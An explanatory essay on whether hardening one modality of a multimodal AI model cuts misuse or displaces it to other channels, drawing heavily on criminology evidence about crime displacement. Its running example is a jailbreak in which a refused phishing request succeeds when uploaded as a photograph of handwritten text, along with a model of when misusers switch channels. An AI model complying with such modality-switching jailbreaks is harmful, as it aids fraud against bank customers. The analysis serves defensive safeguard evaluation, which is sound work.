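# Does hardening one modality of an AI system reduce misuse or move it elsewhere?

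## What does it mean to harden one modality, and what would displacement look like?

A multimodal AI model accepts several kinds of input, usually text and images and often speech and video. Each kind is a modality, or channel. Developers train these models to decline harmful requests and add filters and account rules, but the protection on one channel can be weaker than on another. A developer can harden a weak channel, which means making harmful requests less likely to succeed there. People who were misusing that channel may then give up, or they may switch to another channel or another company's model. Criminologists call this switch displacement, and they have studied it since the 1970s in connection with locks, cameras and police patrols.

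### From a picture or a voice to an answer

*Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the design that most multimodal models follow. The shared core is a large language model. Typed text is split into tokens, which are short pieces of words, and the system uses a table to replace each token with a list of numbers. Photographs and recordings have no entries in that table, so a separate network, the encoder, turns them into lists of numbers, and a small connector converts these into the form that the core uses for words. The core receives the text and the converted images or sound as one sequence and uses all of it to write its answer.

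The core is by far the largest part. *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025) describes a model with 560 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its audio encoder and its vision encoder, which also handles video, have about 600 million parameters each, roughly a thousandth of the total. The core produces text and speech tokens side by side, and a decoder turns the speech tokens into sound.

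A few recent models have no separate encoders. Google's Gemma-4 12B cuts a picture into squares of 48 by 48 pixels and a recording into slices of 40 milliseconds, and passes each piece to the core after one simple calculation. Harwath and colleagues tested whether the core's early layers do what an encoder would otherwise do. They kept a recording fixed, changed the accompanying text and picture, and measured how much the core's internal representation of the recording changed. It hardly changed through the first 12 of 48 layers, where similarity stayed well above 0.9 (1 is a perfect match). Sound, picture and text mixed only in the deeper layers, so even without separate encoders, each input is first processed separately.

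A developer who wants to protect the image channel can filter pictures before they reach the core or train the core itself. The filter does nothing for speech, but the training might protect it, since speech also reaches the core. Only experiments can show whether it does.

### Misuse, safeguards and hardening

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm. *Mapping the misuse of generative AI* (Marchal and Xu, 2024) describes a company that reportedly lost HK$200 million (about US$26 million) after an employee joined a video meeting in which every other participant was a computer-generated imposter. The fake video was an output, whereas hardening a modality concerns inputs, the channels through which a misuser asks for something. A person can ask for a fake video by typing.

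Suppose a company runs an assistant that accepts text, pictures and speech. The assistant refuses a typed request for a phishing email, a message that imitates a bank to steal passwords. A fraudster then writes the same request on paper and uploads a photograph of it, and the assistant produces the email. This is a jailbreak, a manipulation of the prompt that gets around a model's safety rules. The company responds by training the model on such pictures and adding a filter that reads text in uploaded images. These changes harden the image channel but leave speech as it was.

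The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions that developers use to prevent people from eliciting harmful information or actions from a model. System safeguards stop someone who already has access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, while access safeguards keep that person out altogether. The company's new filter is a system safeguard, and closing the fraudster's account would be an access safeguard. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective as new jailbreaks appear. The institute also recommends that developers turn each usage rule into a requirement, so that "users may not do this" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from doing this". Such a requirement covers every channel, so if the assistant must not help with phishing, a company that has fixed only its image channel has not yet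 met it.

The word "hardening" comes from crime prevention, where target hardening means fences, gates and locks. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (Ife, Davies and colleagues, 2019) extends the term to passwords, firewalls and antivirus software. Hardening makes a system more difficult to break into, but not impossible, so a hardened channel can still fail some of the time.

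Developers usually express how often a modality's safeguards fail as an attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the fraction of attacks that a human or automated judge counts as having produced the undesirable behaviour. If 80 of 200 test pictures got a phishing email out of the assistant before hardening and 10 did afterwards, the rate fell from 40% to 5%. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that this rate is an estimate, and that what it estimates depends on the harmful requests in the test, the criteria for success and the conditions of the attack, including how many tries the attacker gets. A 5% rate for images and a 40% rate for speech are comparable only if the testers kept these the same.

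Security researchers often test against an adaptive attacker, a misuser who looks for the weakest channel and changes method when one is blocked. This is a sensible way to find holes, but it assumes the misuser will persist. *Anticipated Consequences*, Hamilton-Smith's paper on evaluating burglary prevention, uses "adapt" more broadly, to cover an offender who responds to a closed opportunity either by moving or by stopping for good. The typical misuser of AI is probably not adaptive in the security researchers' sense. In the nearly 200 media reports that Marchal and Xu collected, far more people exploited easily accessible consumer tools, often without advanced technical skill, than broke through a system's protections. Press coverage is a skewed sample, as Marchal and Xu acknowledge, so this is only weak evidence about misusers in general.

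### Six ways to move

In 1970 steering-column locks became compulsory on new cars in Britain. New cars' share of stolen cars fell from 20.9% in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973, but the overall rate of car theft stayed roughly constant because thieves turned to older cars without the locks. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49* describes this as one of the few documented cases in which displacement cancelled most of the gains.

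The thieves changed their target, which is one of six things that Hamilton-Smith says an offender, or a population of offenders, can change. Each of the six has a counterpart in the example of the fraudster and the photograph.

| Kind of displacement | What changes | Counterpart once the image channel is harder to misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the offence happens | The fraudster keeps the photograph and tries again after the next model update |
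| Place | Where it happens | The fraudster uploads the photograph to another company's assistant |
| Target | Who or what suffers it | The filter catches imitations of large banks, so the fraudster asks for an email that imitates a small firm's payroll office |
| Tactic | The method | The fraudster reads the request aloud to the same assistant |
| Type of offence | The crime itself | The fraudster drops phishing and has the assistant write fake product reviews |
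| Offender | The person | The company closes the fraudster's account, and somebody else takes up the same trade |

Some of these carry over to AI more easily than others. Displacement in time is harder to apply, because a burglar can wait until a patrol ends but a filter runs all the time. Waiting helps only if the protection changes, for instance because a new version of the model has lost some of its training against harmful pictures or somebody has published a new jailbreak.

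Whether misuse has moved to another place depends on what counts as a place. Ife and colleagues propose the term "cyberplace" for websites, services, software and the like. By that definition, a rival's assistant is another place, while speech within the same assistant is another tactic. This matters because the company can find a switch to speech in its own records, but has no record of what a fraudster does after leaving for a rival. Someone who leaves has many other systems to choose from. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested leading models with widely accessible jailbreaks in two areas, offensive cybersecurity and weapons such as chemical and biological ones. Some systems resisted, while others had numerous vulnerabilities. Hugging Face, a site that hosts models for download, had more than a million of them by 2025, with virtually no uniform oversight,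 according to *Unintentional Consequences* (2025).

Criminologists disagree about whether the last row belongs in the table. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* uses "displacement" only for changes that offenders make so that they can keep offending, and calls the arrival of a new person "replacement". This distinction is harder to apply to AI services because a banned user can open a second account and appear in the records as a new customer.

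An offender can also change several things at once. Hamilton-Smith gives the example of a thief who moves to another neighbourhood because of new street lights, then changes method to suit the opportunities there. Similarly, a fraudster changes both place and tactic by moving to a rival's assistant that accepts speech but not pictures, and switching from pictures to speech.

### Benign and malign displacement

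Displacement is benign when the displaced activity does less harm than the original and malign when it does more. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, it can be benign if the new crime is less serious, as when robbers turn to petty theft, if it falls on less vulnerable people or is spread over more victims instead of hitting the same few repeatedly, or if there is less of it. If a measure prevents 100 crimes in one area and 50 reappear next door, the town still has 50 fewer crimes. Hamilton-Smith describes a project in the English town of Burnley where criminal damage rose while burglary prevention was under way. He hypothesized that part of the increase came from burglars who had tried to get into houses and failed, in which case the extra damage would be a sign that the project was working.

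Displacement is probably benign when a fraudster gives up phishing for fake reviews, or switches to speech and succeeds less often. It would be malign if the fraudster downloaded a model that has no safeguards and keeps no records for anyone to inspect. The assistant used to refuse most of this person's requests, but the new model refuses none, including requests for things worse than phishing. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a review of crime prevention studies, advises practitioners to compare the harm a measure causes with the harm it prevents, and notes that the literature seldom reports this comparison.

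Hardening can also reduce harm in places it was not meant to protect. *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (Clarke and Weisburd, 1994) gave this effect its standard name, diffusion of benefits, and defined it as the spread of a measure's benefits beyond the places, people, crimes or times it targets. Its clearest example is a fleet of 80 double-deck buses in the north of England. The operator put live cameras on two buses and dummy cameras on three, and vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet, apparently because children could not tell which buses had cameras. A fraudster whose photographs suddenly stop working might similarly assume that the company now watches speech as well, and stop. Cross-modal transfer can produce the same result without changing the fraudster's beliefs, because training on pictures makes the shared core decline spoken requests too.

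Displacement is not the usual outcome in crime research either. A 2008 review, summarised by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, found displacement in 26% of the instances where researchers had looked for it, and diffusion in 27%.

### An open channel and actual switching

After a company hardens its model's image channel, a tester reads the same phishing requests aloud and finds that 40% still succeed. This shows that the speech channel is open, but only data on what fraudsters do could show that they have moved to it. Some of those who used images may never think of speech, or may not find it worth the trouble. Others may leave for a rival's model, in which case speech misuse would not rise even though the channel is open.

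In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that assesses misuse risk in two steps. Testers first estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. The developer then uses this estimate in a separate model of uplift, the harm that the system makes possible beyond what misusers could do with other available tools. This second step requires assumptions about how people respond to the effort required, and testing the AI model cannot establish those assumptions.

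Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on more than 100 million posts made over more than 15 years on cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found that cybercriminals who adopt AI mostly use mainstream products rather than tools built for crime, and they saw encouraging evidence that guardrails have real effects on the growth of new harms. This is better evidence of how misusers behave than any attack success rate, but it concerns guardrails in general and does not settle what happens when a developer hardens one modality and leaves another alone.

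Data that show no displacement are also hard to interpret. Clarke and Weisburd quote the criminologist Ken Pease on burglars who switch to different crimes, some to robbery, some to cheque fraud and some to drug dealing. In his example, even if every one of them kept offending, the effect would be indistinguishable from the normal variation in crime rates.

A little arithmetic shows how the two claims fit together. Let $c$ stand for any option open to a misuser, whether a channel of the assistant or a tool elsewhere. Total harm is then

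$$H = \sum_c n_c \, p_c \, h_c$$

where $n_c$ is the number of harmful attempts through that option, $p_c$ the share that succeed and $h_c$ the average harm of a success. Laboratory tests estimate $p_c$. Displacement is a change in $n_c$, and when it is benign or malign in kind it changes $h_c$ as well. The consortium MLCommons draws a similar line in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), where risk combines the likelihood of a harmful outcome with its severity and an attack is only the mechanism that brings it about.

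Suppose the assistant received 1,000 harmful requests a month as pictures and 100 as speech, that 40% of each succeeded, and that every success did equal harm. That makes 440 successes. The company then cuts the success rate for pictures to 5%, and 600 of the 1,000 picture requests move to speech. Successes through pictures fall 95%, from 400 to 20, but total successes fall only 32%, to 300. If all 1,000 requests had moved, the total would have stayed at 440. If none had moved, and half of the speech users had stopped out of fear, it would have fallen to 70. In all three cases, the attack success rates are 5% for pictures and 40% for speech.

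The question is whether $H$ falls when a developer hardens one channel, and by how much. The sum must include the model's other channels and other companies' products.

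## Does crime simply move when one opportunity is closed?

Criminologists have checked more than a hundred crime prevention projects for displacement and have rarely found that it cancelled the gains. But most of these checks covered only nearby places, and a very large experiment in Bogotá had less encouraging results.

### What the counts show

In 1993 the criminologist John Eck reviewed 33 studies and found substantial displacement in three. In 1994 Hesseling reviewed 55 studies and found no displacement in 40% of them. In *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) point out that these early reviews covered few studies and often had to rely on whatever the original researchers chose to report.

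The figures of 26% for displacement and 27% for diffusion of benefits come from a larger review, Guerette and Bowers's *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009). It covers situational crime prevention, which changes the setting of a crime, for example with locks, cameras or street closures, instead of trying to change offenders. Guerette and Bowers found 102 evaluations that allowed some check for displacement or diffusion. Many allowed several checks, on different areas or types of crime, which gave 574 observations. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers independently read each one and recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion.

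In *The Evidence on Displacement*, the Center sorts 572 of these observations by what the offenders may have changed.

| What may have changed | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Tactic | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |

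The usual claim that diffusion is at least as likely as displacement holds for place, where diffusion was more common, but not for the other kinds of change. The other four rows add up to 84 cases of displacement (28%) and 52 of diffusion (17%) in 300 observations. Only 49 observations cover changes of tactic, such as a switch from pictures to speech.

None of these percentages measures how much crime moved. An evaluation in which two burglaries moved next door counts the same as one in which two hundred did. For 13 studies, Guerette and Bowers had enough data to compare the change in crime nearby with the project's effect in the target area. Where crime did move nearby, the increase tended to be smaller than the reduction in the target area, so on average the projects still reduced crime. This comparison is more useful than the percentages, but it covers only about an eighth of the evaluations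 and only movement between places.

The percentages also depend on what is counted. CREST searched for peer-reviewed studies published up to March 2021 and found 69 that tried to measure displacement. Of these, 38 (55%) showed signs of it, about twice the rate in Guerette and Bowers. Part of the gap probably exists because CREST counted studies instead of observations. If researchers check six neighbouring areas and find an increase in one, the whole study counts as showing displacement, but only one of its six observations does.

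CREST reports an even higher figure for diffusion, 30 of 33 studies (91%), and concludes that diffusion is more likely than displacement. That conclusion is shaky because far fewer researchers looked for diffusion, and some may have done so only after noticing that crime had fallen nearby. Bowers and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 44 evaluations of policing. Evaluators reported diffusion in 43% of them, reported its absence in 5%, and did not examine it in most of the rest. The rate among evaluations that reported on diffusion is therefore about 90%, close to CREST's. Guerette and Bowers, whose reviewers coded every observation for both effects, found diffusion in 27% of them.

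Displacement in CREST's review was again mostly a change of place, which 28 studies reported. Half of these concerned surveillance, mainly police patrols. Only three studies reported a change of tactic, two after burglary prevention measures such as stronger doors and one after closer guarding against piracy. One study, of the port of Rotterdam, reported a change of offender that a count of break-ins alone would have missed. After the port tightened its security, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking, for instance by providing access cards or helping traffickers bypass checks.

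### How much crime moves

To estimate volumes, Bowers and colleagues reviewed 44 evaluations of police projects in small areas, including extra patrols, crackdowns and problem-oriented policing, in which officers study a specific problem and design a response to it. Only five of the evaluations were randomised, and 25 had no control area. But 16 reported the number of crimes before and after the project in the target area, a control area, and a buffer zone to which crime might move, usually a ring around the target area.

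The researchers summarised each comparison as an odds ratio. Suppose burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the target area and from 100 to 80 in the control area. Without the project, we would expect 80 burglaries in the target area too, so the odds ratio is 80 divided by 60, or 1.33. A ratio above 1 means crime fell relative to the control area. The same calculation for the buffer zone gives a ratio above 1 if benefits spread there and below 1 if crime moved in.

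Some studies allowed several comparisons, for instance because they covered more than one type of crime, so Bowers and colleagues averaged the most favourable and least favourable comparisons separately. For smaller groups of studies, they averaged over the possible combinations. The table gives their results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Studies | Target areas | Buffer zones |
|---|---|---|
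| Most favourable comparisons (16 studies) | 1.39 (1.22–1.59) | 1.14 |
| Least favourable comparisons (15) | 1.15 (1.05–1.27) | 1.04 (0.95–1.13) |
| Randomised experiments (5) | 1.34 (1.13–1.46) | 1.15 (1.01–1.33) |
| Studies without randomisation (11) | 1.08 (1.02–1.16) | 1.01 (0.97–1.05) |
| Extra police (8) | 1.19 (1.06–1.33) | 1.00 (0.96–1.10) |
| Problem-oriented and community policing (6) | 1.20 (1.08–1.34) | 1.07 (0.99–1.17) |

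None of the averages shows more crime than expected in the buffer zones. In the least favourable comparisons, crime was about 13% lower than expected in the target areas and 4% lower in the buffer zones, although the 4% could be due to chance. The randomised experiments are the best evidence because they assigned the project to areas at random, and in those experiments crime fell in the buffer zones as well.

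Still, the interval for the least favourable comparisons reaches down to 0.95, which would mean about 5% more crime in the buffer zones. Even a rise this small could cancel the benefit, because a buffer zone can contain more crime than the area it surrounds. If there were 100 crimes in the target area and 300 in the buffer zone, a 13% fall in the target area would prevent 13 crimes and a 5% rise in the buffer zone would add 15. The meta-analysis makes full displacement look unlikely but does not rule it out.

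The ratios for the buffer zones varied between studies by more than chance would explain, so the average may combine places where crime moved with places where benefits spread. The type of policing may partly explain this variation. Extra police made no difference on average to crime in the buffer zones, whereas problem-oriented projects were associated with a small and uncertain reduction.

Telep, Weisburd and colleagues (2014), in *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, reviewed projects in larger areas. They found 43 studies, none randomised, and could combine the results of 20. Crime fell significantly in the target areas, and there was no significant evidence of either displacement or diffusion. A meta-analysis of 20 studies can miss a modest effect, so this result doesn't show that no crime moved. The evaluation organisation 3ie rates its confidence in both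 this review and the one by Bowers and colleagues as "low".

### An experiment designed to detect displacement

Most evaluators focused on whether a project worked and treated displacement as a side issue. *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd and colleagues, 2010) made displacement the main question, which as far as the researchers knew nobody had done before. They chose two sites in Jersey City, New Jersey, one with a lot of drug and violent crime and the other with a lot of prostitution. The police concentrated an unusually high level of enforcement on each site, and the researchers studied what happened in the areas immediately around it. If crime simply moves around the corner, so much enforcement in such small areas should make the movement visible.

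The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that benefits spread to both surrounding areas studied, where general disorder also fell. The Center considers displacement to the immediate surroundings particularly likely at drug and prostitution markets, because offenders travel to them for known opportunities. The result is therefore stronger evidence than it would be for a crime such as vandalism. One possible explanation is that rival offenders already controlled the neighbouring markets and kept newcomers out. But the researchers studied only two sites in one city and looked mainly for immediate movement to adjacent areas.

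### Bogotá

The strongest contrary evidence comes from hot spots policing, in which police concentrate on the streets with the most crime. For *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021), Blattman, Green and colleagues worked with the city of Bogotá to randomly assign 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. In a 2019 draft, Blattman and colleagues note that the median hot spots study has fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, too few to detect small effects on the surrounding streets.

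Police in Bogotá added 77 minutes of patrol a day on 756 streets, where the usual amount was about 92 minutes. A "street" was the stretch between two intersections. The city assigned 201 streets to street-light repairs and rubbish collection, and 75 of these also got the extra patrols. The researchers had police data on reported crimes for every street in the city, so they could look for changes on tens of thousands of streets within 250 metres of a treated one.

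They estimated that reported crimes fell by about 100 on the treated streets and rose by about 900 on the surrounding ones, a net increase of about 800, or 2% of the city's reported crime. Streets near the extra patrols had an average of only 0.017 additional crimes each over the eight months, or one for every 59 streets, but there were 52,095 such streets.

None of these totals is statistically significant. The 90% confidence interval for the net change runs from 583 fewer crimes to 1,720 more. In the published paper, Blattman and colleagues conclude that the programme did not meaningfully reduce crime and that some crime moved nearby. They rule out a total reduction of more than 2%.

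Blattman and colleagues estimate in the draft that property crimes rose by 990 across the city while violent crimes fell by 177, including 60 fewer homicides and sexual assaults. Neither change is significant on its own, but the difference between them is significant at the 10% level. They suggest that a thief with a plan can carry it out on another street, whereas a violent impulse may pass.

The Bogotá totals are weaker evidence of displacement than they look. If offenders only relocate, the increase elsewhere cannot exceed the number of crimes prevented. The estimated increase is nine times the decrease, so chance or some other cause must account for most of it. The experiment is also compatible with diffusion. A 2% fall in the city's crime would be about 800 crimes, eight times the estimated fall on the treated streets, so crime could also have fallen substantially on the surrounding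 streets.

It is unclear whether there was much crime to displace, because neither patrols nor municipal services alone had a statistically significant effect on crime on the treated streets, though the two together did. CEBCP's *Micro Places*, a summary of the published study, reports that crime fell by 45.6% on the 75 streets that received both. In the draft, the figure was 57%, and Blattman and colleagues urged caution because the estimate came from so few streets and depended on how they adjusted for earlier crime. Bowers and colleagues think that in studies without randomisation it is reasonable to look for displacement only where the project reduced crime in the target area.

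However, the Bogotá result exposes a weakness in earlier research. An increase in crime too small to notice on any single street can outweigh the gains if it occurs on enough streets, and few evaluators had the data to check for this.

### What evaluators may have missed

The buffer zones in earlier studies may have been too small to detect displaced crime. Blattman and colleagues point out that some evaluators examined only one or two blocks around the target, and that some measured the effects after the extra policing had ended rather than during it. They argue that, even together, the earlier studies almost certainly cannot rule out large increases in nearby crime.

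Criminologists reasonably answer the point about distance by noting that offenders prefer places they know. Displaced crime should therefore be most common close to the target, so researchers who find none there have searched the most likely area. Bowers and colleagues also found similar results for small, medium and large target areas. In Britain, evaluators of the New Deal for Communities, a neighbourhood programme, examined 383 buffer zones. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, they found diffusion in 23% of the zones, displacement in 2% and neither in 75%. These findings are reassuring about offenders for whom distance matters, but they are weaker evidence about offenders with a strong and lasting motive. For example, Blattman and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Mexican drug traffickers responded to enforcement by moving to nearby municipalities.

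A larger buffer zone would not help researchers detect offenders who switch to a different crime in the same place. Researchers can check for this if they can guess which crime offenders would switch to. When Sweden introduced new identification procedures for cheques, cheque fraud fell sharply, and the Center reports no sign of a move to a range of other conceivable crimes. After New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, robberies at the machines fell without an increase in bank robberies or other robberies. However, CREST found a study in which vehicle theft, bicycle theft, robbery and theft from the person all rose after burglary security devices were installed.

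Guessing where offenders will go is harder when they scatter, like the burglars in Ken Pease's example. The Center adds that offenders may move to a jurisdiction that supplies no data, or switch to crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud, or seldom reported, such as shoplifting. It accepts that the published figures may therefore understate displacement, but still considers displacement much less of a problem than people once believed. The evidence supports this view for movement between nearby places. The Center's table has fewer observations for changes of tactic or offence, and displacement is more common than diffusion in them.

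Publication bias, the tendency of some results to stay unpublished, could also distort the findings, since nearly all the evaluations in Bowers and colleagues' review were published. The reviewers used a statistical method that estimates how many results are missing and adds them back. This lowered the average for the buffer zones from 1.15 to 1.10 in the most favourable comparisons and left it unchanged in the least favourable ones, so publication bias does not seem to explain why displacement is so hard to find.

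Arrests may explain some of what looks like diffusion after a police crackdown, because an offender in custody commits no crimes in either the target area or the buffer zone. Bowers and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they consider it unlikely to be the main explanation, since Guerette and Bowers found a similar pattern for situational measures, which mostly do not rely on arrests. In Bogotá, the extra patrols did not lead to more arrests, so custody cannot have hidden displacement there.

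The studies suggest that closing an opportunity usually reduces total crime and that any displacement is usually partial, but the amount varies. Britain's steering locks lost most of their benefit to displacement, while the bus cameras protected the whole fleet. A company that hardens its image channel therefore cannot assume that 26% of the blocked requests will come back as speech. The 26% in Guerette and Bowers is the share of observations that showed any sign of displacement, and the share of crimes that moved could be much lower or much higher.

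## When do offenders switch, and do the same conditions hold for AI misuse?

Criminologists usually use rational choice theory to explain why some measures displace crime while others also reduce crime they didn't target. In this theory, offenders weigh what they expect to gain from a crime against its effort and risk. *Understanding Crime Displacement* (Cornish and Clarke, 1987) applied the theory to displacement. Many earlier criminologists had assumed that motivation fixes the amount of crime and that circumstances change only its form, which would make displacement inevitable.

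### The condition for switching

Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, writes a car thief's decision as an inequality. A buyer pays the thief $B$ for delivering the car. The attempt fails with probability $P$, in which case the thief goes to jail and suffers a loss $J$. Finding and taking the car costs $C$ whether or not the attempt succeeds. The thief goes ahead if

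$$B(1-P) - JP \ge C$$

Switching adds another cost, because an offender who loses a familiar route has to find and learn a new one. Suppose a misuser of an AI system wants to make $N$ requests. On route $j$, each request succeeds with probability $p_j$ and each success is worth $v$. Each attempt costs $e_j$ in effort and $r_j$ in expected losses from getting caught. If finding and learning the route costs $s_j$ once, the misuser moves there only if

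$$N(p_j v - e_j - r_j) > s_j$$

If several routes meet this condition, the misuser picks the one with the largest surplus. If none does, the misuser stops.

Suppose a fraudster values each phishing email at £2, 40% of spoken requests succeed, and each request costs 20p in effort and 10p in expected losses from a ban. Each request then gains the fraudster 50p on average. If learning to misuse the speech channel takes £5 worth of time, someone who plans 100 requests will switch to speech and someone who plans three will give up. If learning takes only 5p worth of time, both will switch. But if only 10% of spoken requests succeeded, each request would lose the fraudster 10p on average, and neither would switch however easy the channel was to learn.

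The condition may also explain why displacement is often partial. A person who chose pictures when speech was available presumably preferred pictures, so switching to speech may not be worth the trouble. This reasoning fails if the person had never thought of speech and tries it only after a refusal. It also considers only what the misuser gains, not the harm to others, so the displacement that does occur can still be malign.

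According to Hesseling, in *Displacement*, offenders are most likely to switch when the alternatives are familiar or share the features that attracted them to the original crime. Motorcycle thefts in Germany fell after helmets became compulsory, and Clarke and Weisburd report no substantial shift to car or bicycle theft. They suggest that neither offers the thrill of a motorcycle, that cars may be harder to steal, and that bicycles are more limited as transport. This is plausible, but a rise in car thefts could have been explained just as easily, since cars and motorcycles both provide transport. Rational choice theory predicts displacement only if somebody estimates the drawbacks and benefits of each option before the original one is blocked.

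### Why benefits can spread

Offenders act on what they believe about success and risk, and they can be wrong. Clarke and Weisburd distinguish two ways this spreads a measure's benefits. In the first, which they call deterrence, offenders overestimate how far the measure reaches. A university library installed an electronic security system that protected books but could not detect stolen audiovisual cassettes, and cassette thefts fell as much as book thefts. At an English university, thefts and vandalism in the car parks fell from 138 incidents to 65 in the year after a camera went up. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports an equal decline in the one car park the camera did not cover.

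Protecting a small share of targets may be enough to deter offenders. Annoying phone calls fell by about 20% in parts of New Jersey after the introduction of Caller-ID, which shows the caller's number. Only 1 to 2% of customers had it, but callers could not tell which ones.

The second process is discouragement, in which offenders conclude that a crime is no longer worth the effort, even though the risk of arrest has not changed. On one British housing estate, burglars often targeted coin-fed gas and electricity meters. The meters were removed only from homes that had been burgled, but the risk of burglary fell across the whole estate, probably because burglars could no longer count on finding cash. After London post offices installed screens to stop over-the-counter robberies, robberies of staff and customers whom the screens did not protect also fell.

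These cases show that benefits can spread, but not how often. Clarke and Weisburd acknowledge that nobody had set out to measure diffusion and that researchers had always come across it by accident. A general fall in crime could also look like diffusion in some of these places.

### Hijackings and payment cards

Airport metal detectors are a well-known example of a measure that left attackers with close substitutes. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) used quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 to estimate how the numbers of different types of transnational terrorist attack changed after each of six policies. The model was a vector autoregression, in which the number of attacks of each type depends on recent numbers of every type. Metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building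 and hold hostages. Fortifying embassies reduced barricade missions in the long run but increased assassinations.

In the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, Enders compares terrorist groups to firms that economise on scarce resources. When one type of attack requires more resources, they switch to similar ones. Kidnappings and barricade missions are natural substitutes for hijackings because they also produce hostages. But the metal detectors also reduced attacks classed as diplomatic incidents, which they did not target, so they seem to have displaced some attacks and prevented others.

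This evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised experiment, because other events could have changed terrorists' behaviour at the same time. In its summary of a systematic review, Public Safety Canada accepts that metal detectors reduce hijackings but says only that they may displace terrorism to other attacks. It also notes that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism. In *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11*, Gaibulloev and Sandler (2019) find that many later policies also shifted attacks elsewhere. They think governments rely too much on defences that deflect attacks and too little on weakening terrorist groups, which protects every potential target.

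Payment cards are a better comparison for multimodal AI, because the same card works through several channels. In the mid-2000s British banks introduced chip-and-PIN cards, which are much harder to counterfeit than cards with a magnetic stripe. The chip does not protect purchases made online, by phone or by post. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons (2005), losses on these remote purchases rose from £70.2 million in the first half of 2004 to £90.6 million in the first half of 2005, while total card losses fell from £252.6 million to £219.4 million. All other card losses therefore fell by £53.6 million. Even if the whole £20.4 million increase in remote fraud was displacement, it offset only 38% of this reduction.

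Remote card fraud would probably have grown a lot even without chip cards, so not all of the increase was displacement. Electronic Payments International reports that losses on remote purchases rose by 243% between 2001 and 2008, while online shopping grew by 524%. Total card fraud reached £609.9 million in 2008, mostly on remote purchases and on stolen British card details used abroad, according to The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* (2009). But people were also using cards much more, and losses fell from 0.14% of card spending in 2004 to 0.12% in 2008.

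Criminals also copied British cards and used the copies in countries that still relied on magnetic stripes. They had fewer places to do this as other countries adopted chips. Counterfeit losses on British cards fell from £169.8 million in 2008 to £24.2 million in 2017, according to King (2019), in *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (EMV is the chip standard). In Australia, cash machines got chip readers two or three years after shops did. Counterfeit fraud continued at the machines through 2016 and then fell to its lowest level since the change to chips began.

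The United States adopted chips late, from 2015, and Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed found no surge in remote fraud on debit cards. On the largest networks, losses per $10,000 of remote spending rose from $14.30 to $16.90 in the two years before the change and by less than $2 in the two years after it. Hayashi suggests two explanations. Criminals had little reason to switch to remote fraud because they could still commit fraud in shops, as cards kept their magnetic stripes and often needed no PIN. American companies had also already adopted fairly advanced tools against remote fraud. However, King reports a faster rise across credit and debit cards together, from $15.50 to $18.70 between 2015 and 2016, while the rate for in-person purchases fell.

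If Hayashi's second explanation is right, hardening one channel displaces less misuse when the neighbouring channels are already well protected. France's experience fits this. By 2017, 41% of remote payments there used an additional online identity check, and both remote fraud and total card fraud had fallen for two years. But criminals now trick customers into revealing the one-time passcodes that such checks rely on, according to UK Finance, the British banks' trade association.

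### Hidden and known car trackers

Lojack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car that lets police find the car if it is stolen. In the United States, no sticker marked the cars that had it, so thieves could not tell which ones did. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply where Lojack became available, with no appreciable change in other crimes.

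NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of the study's working paper, reports one fewer theft a year for every three trackers installed in central cities. After Lojack arrived, theft rates fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach, though other causes may have contributed. Most of the total benefit came from lower theft for everyone, so owners of the device and their insurers received less than 10% of it.

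Only about 2% of cars had Lojack, but at that rate a professional thief who steals 100 cars at random has an 87% chance of taking at least one with the device. Uncertainty about which cars had it is probably not the whole explanation, though. The arrest rate was three times higher for stolen cars with Lojack, and in Los Angeles alone the device led police to 53 "chop shops", where stolen cars are dismantled for parts.

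Thieves in Mexico knew which cars to avoid because Ford installed Lojack in every new car of certain models sold in four states, and its dealers advertised this heavily. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) uses insurers' theft reports from 1999 to 2004 to compare theft risk before and after the programme, allowing for different trends in each state. The main analysis does not use other states as a control group, because thefts could have been displaced to them.

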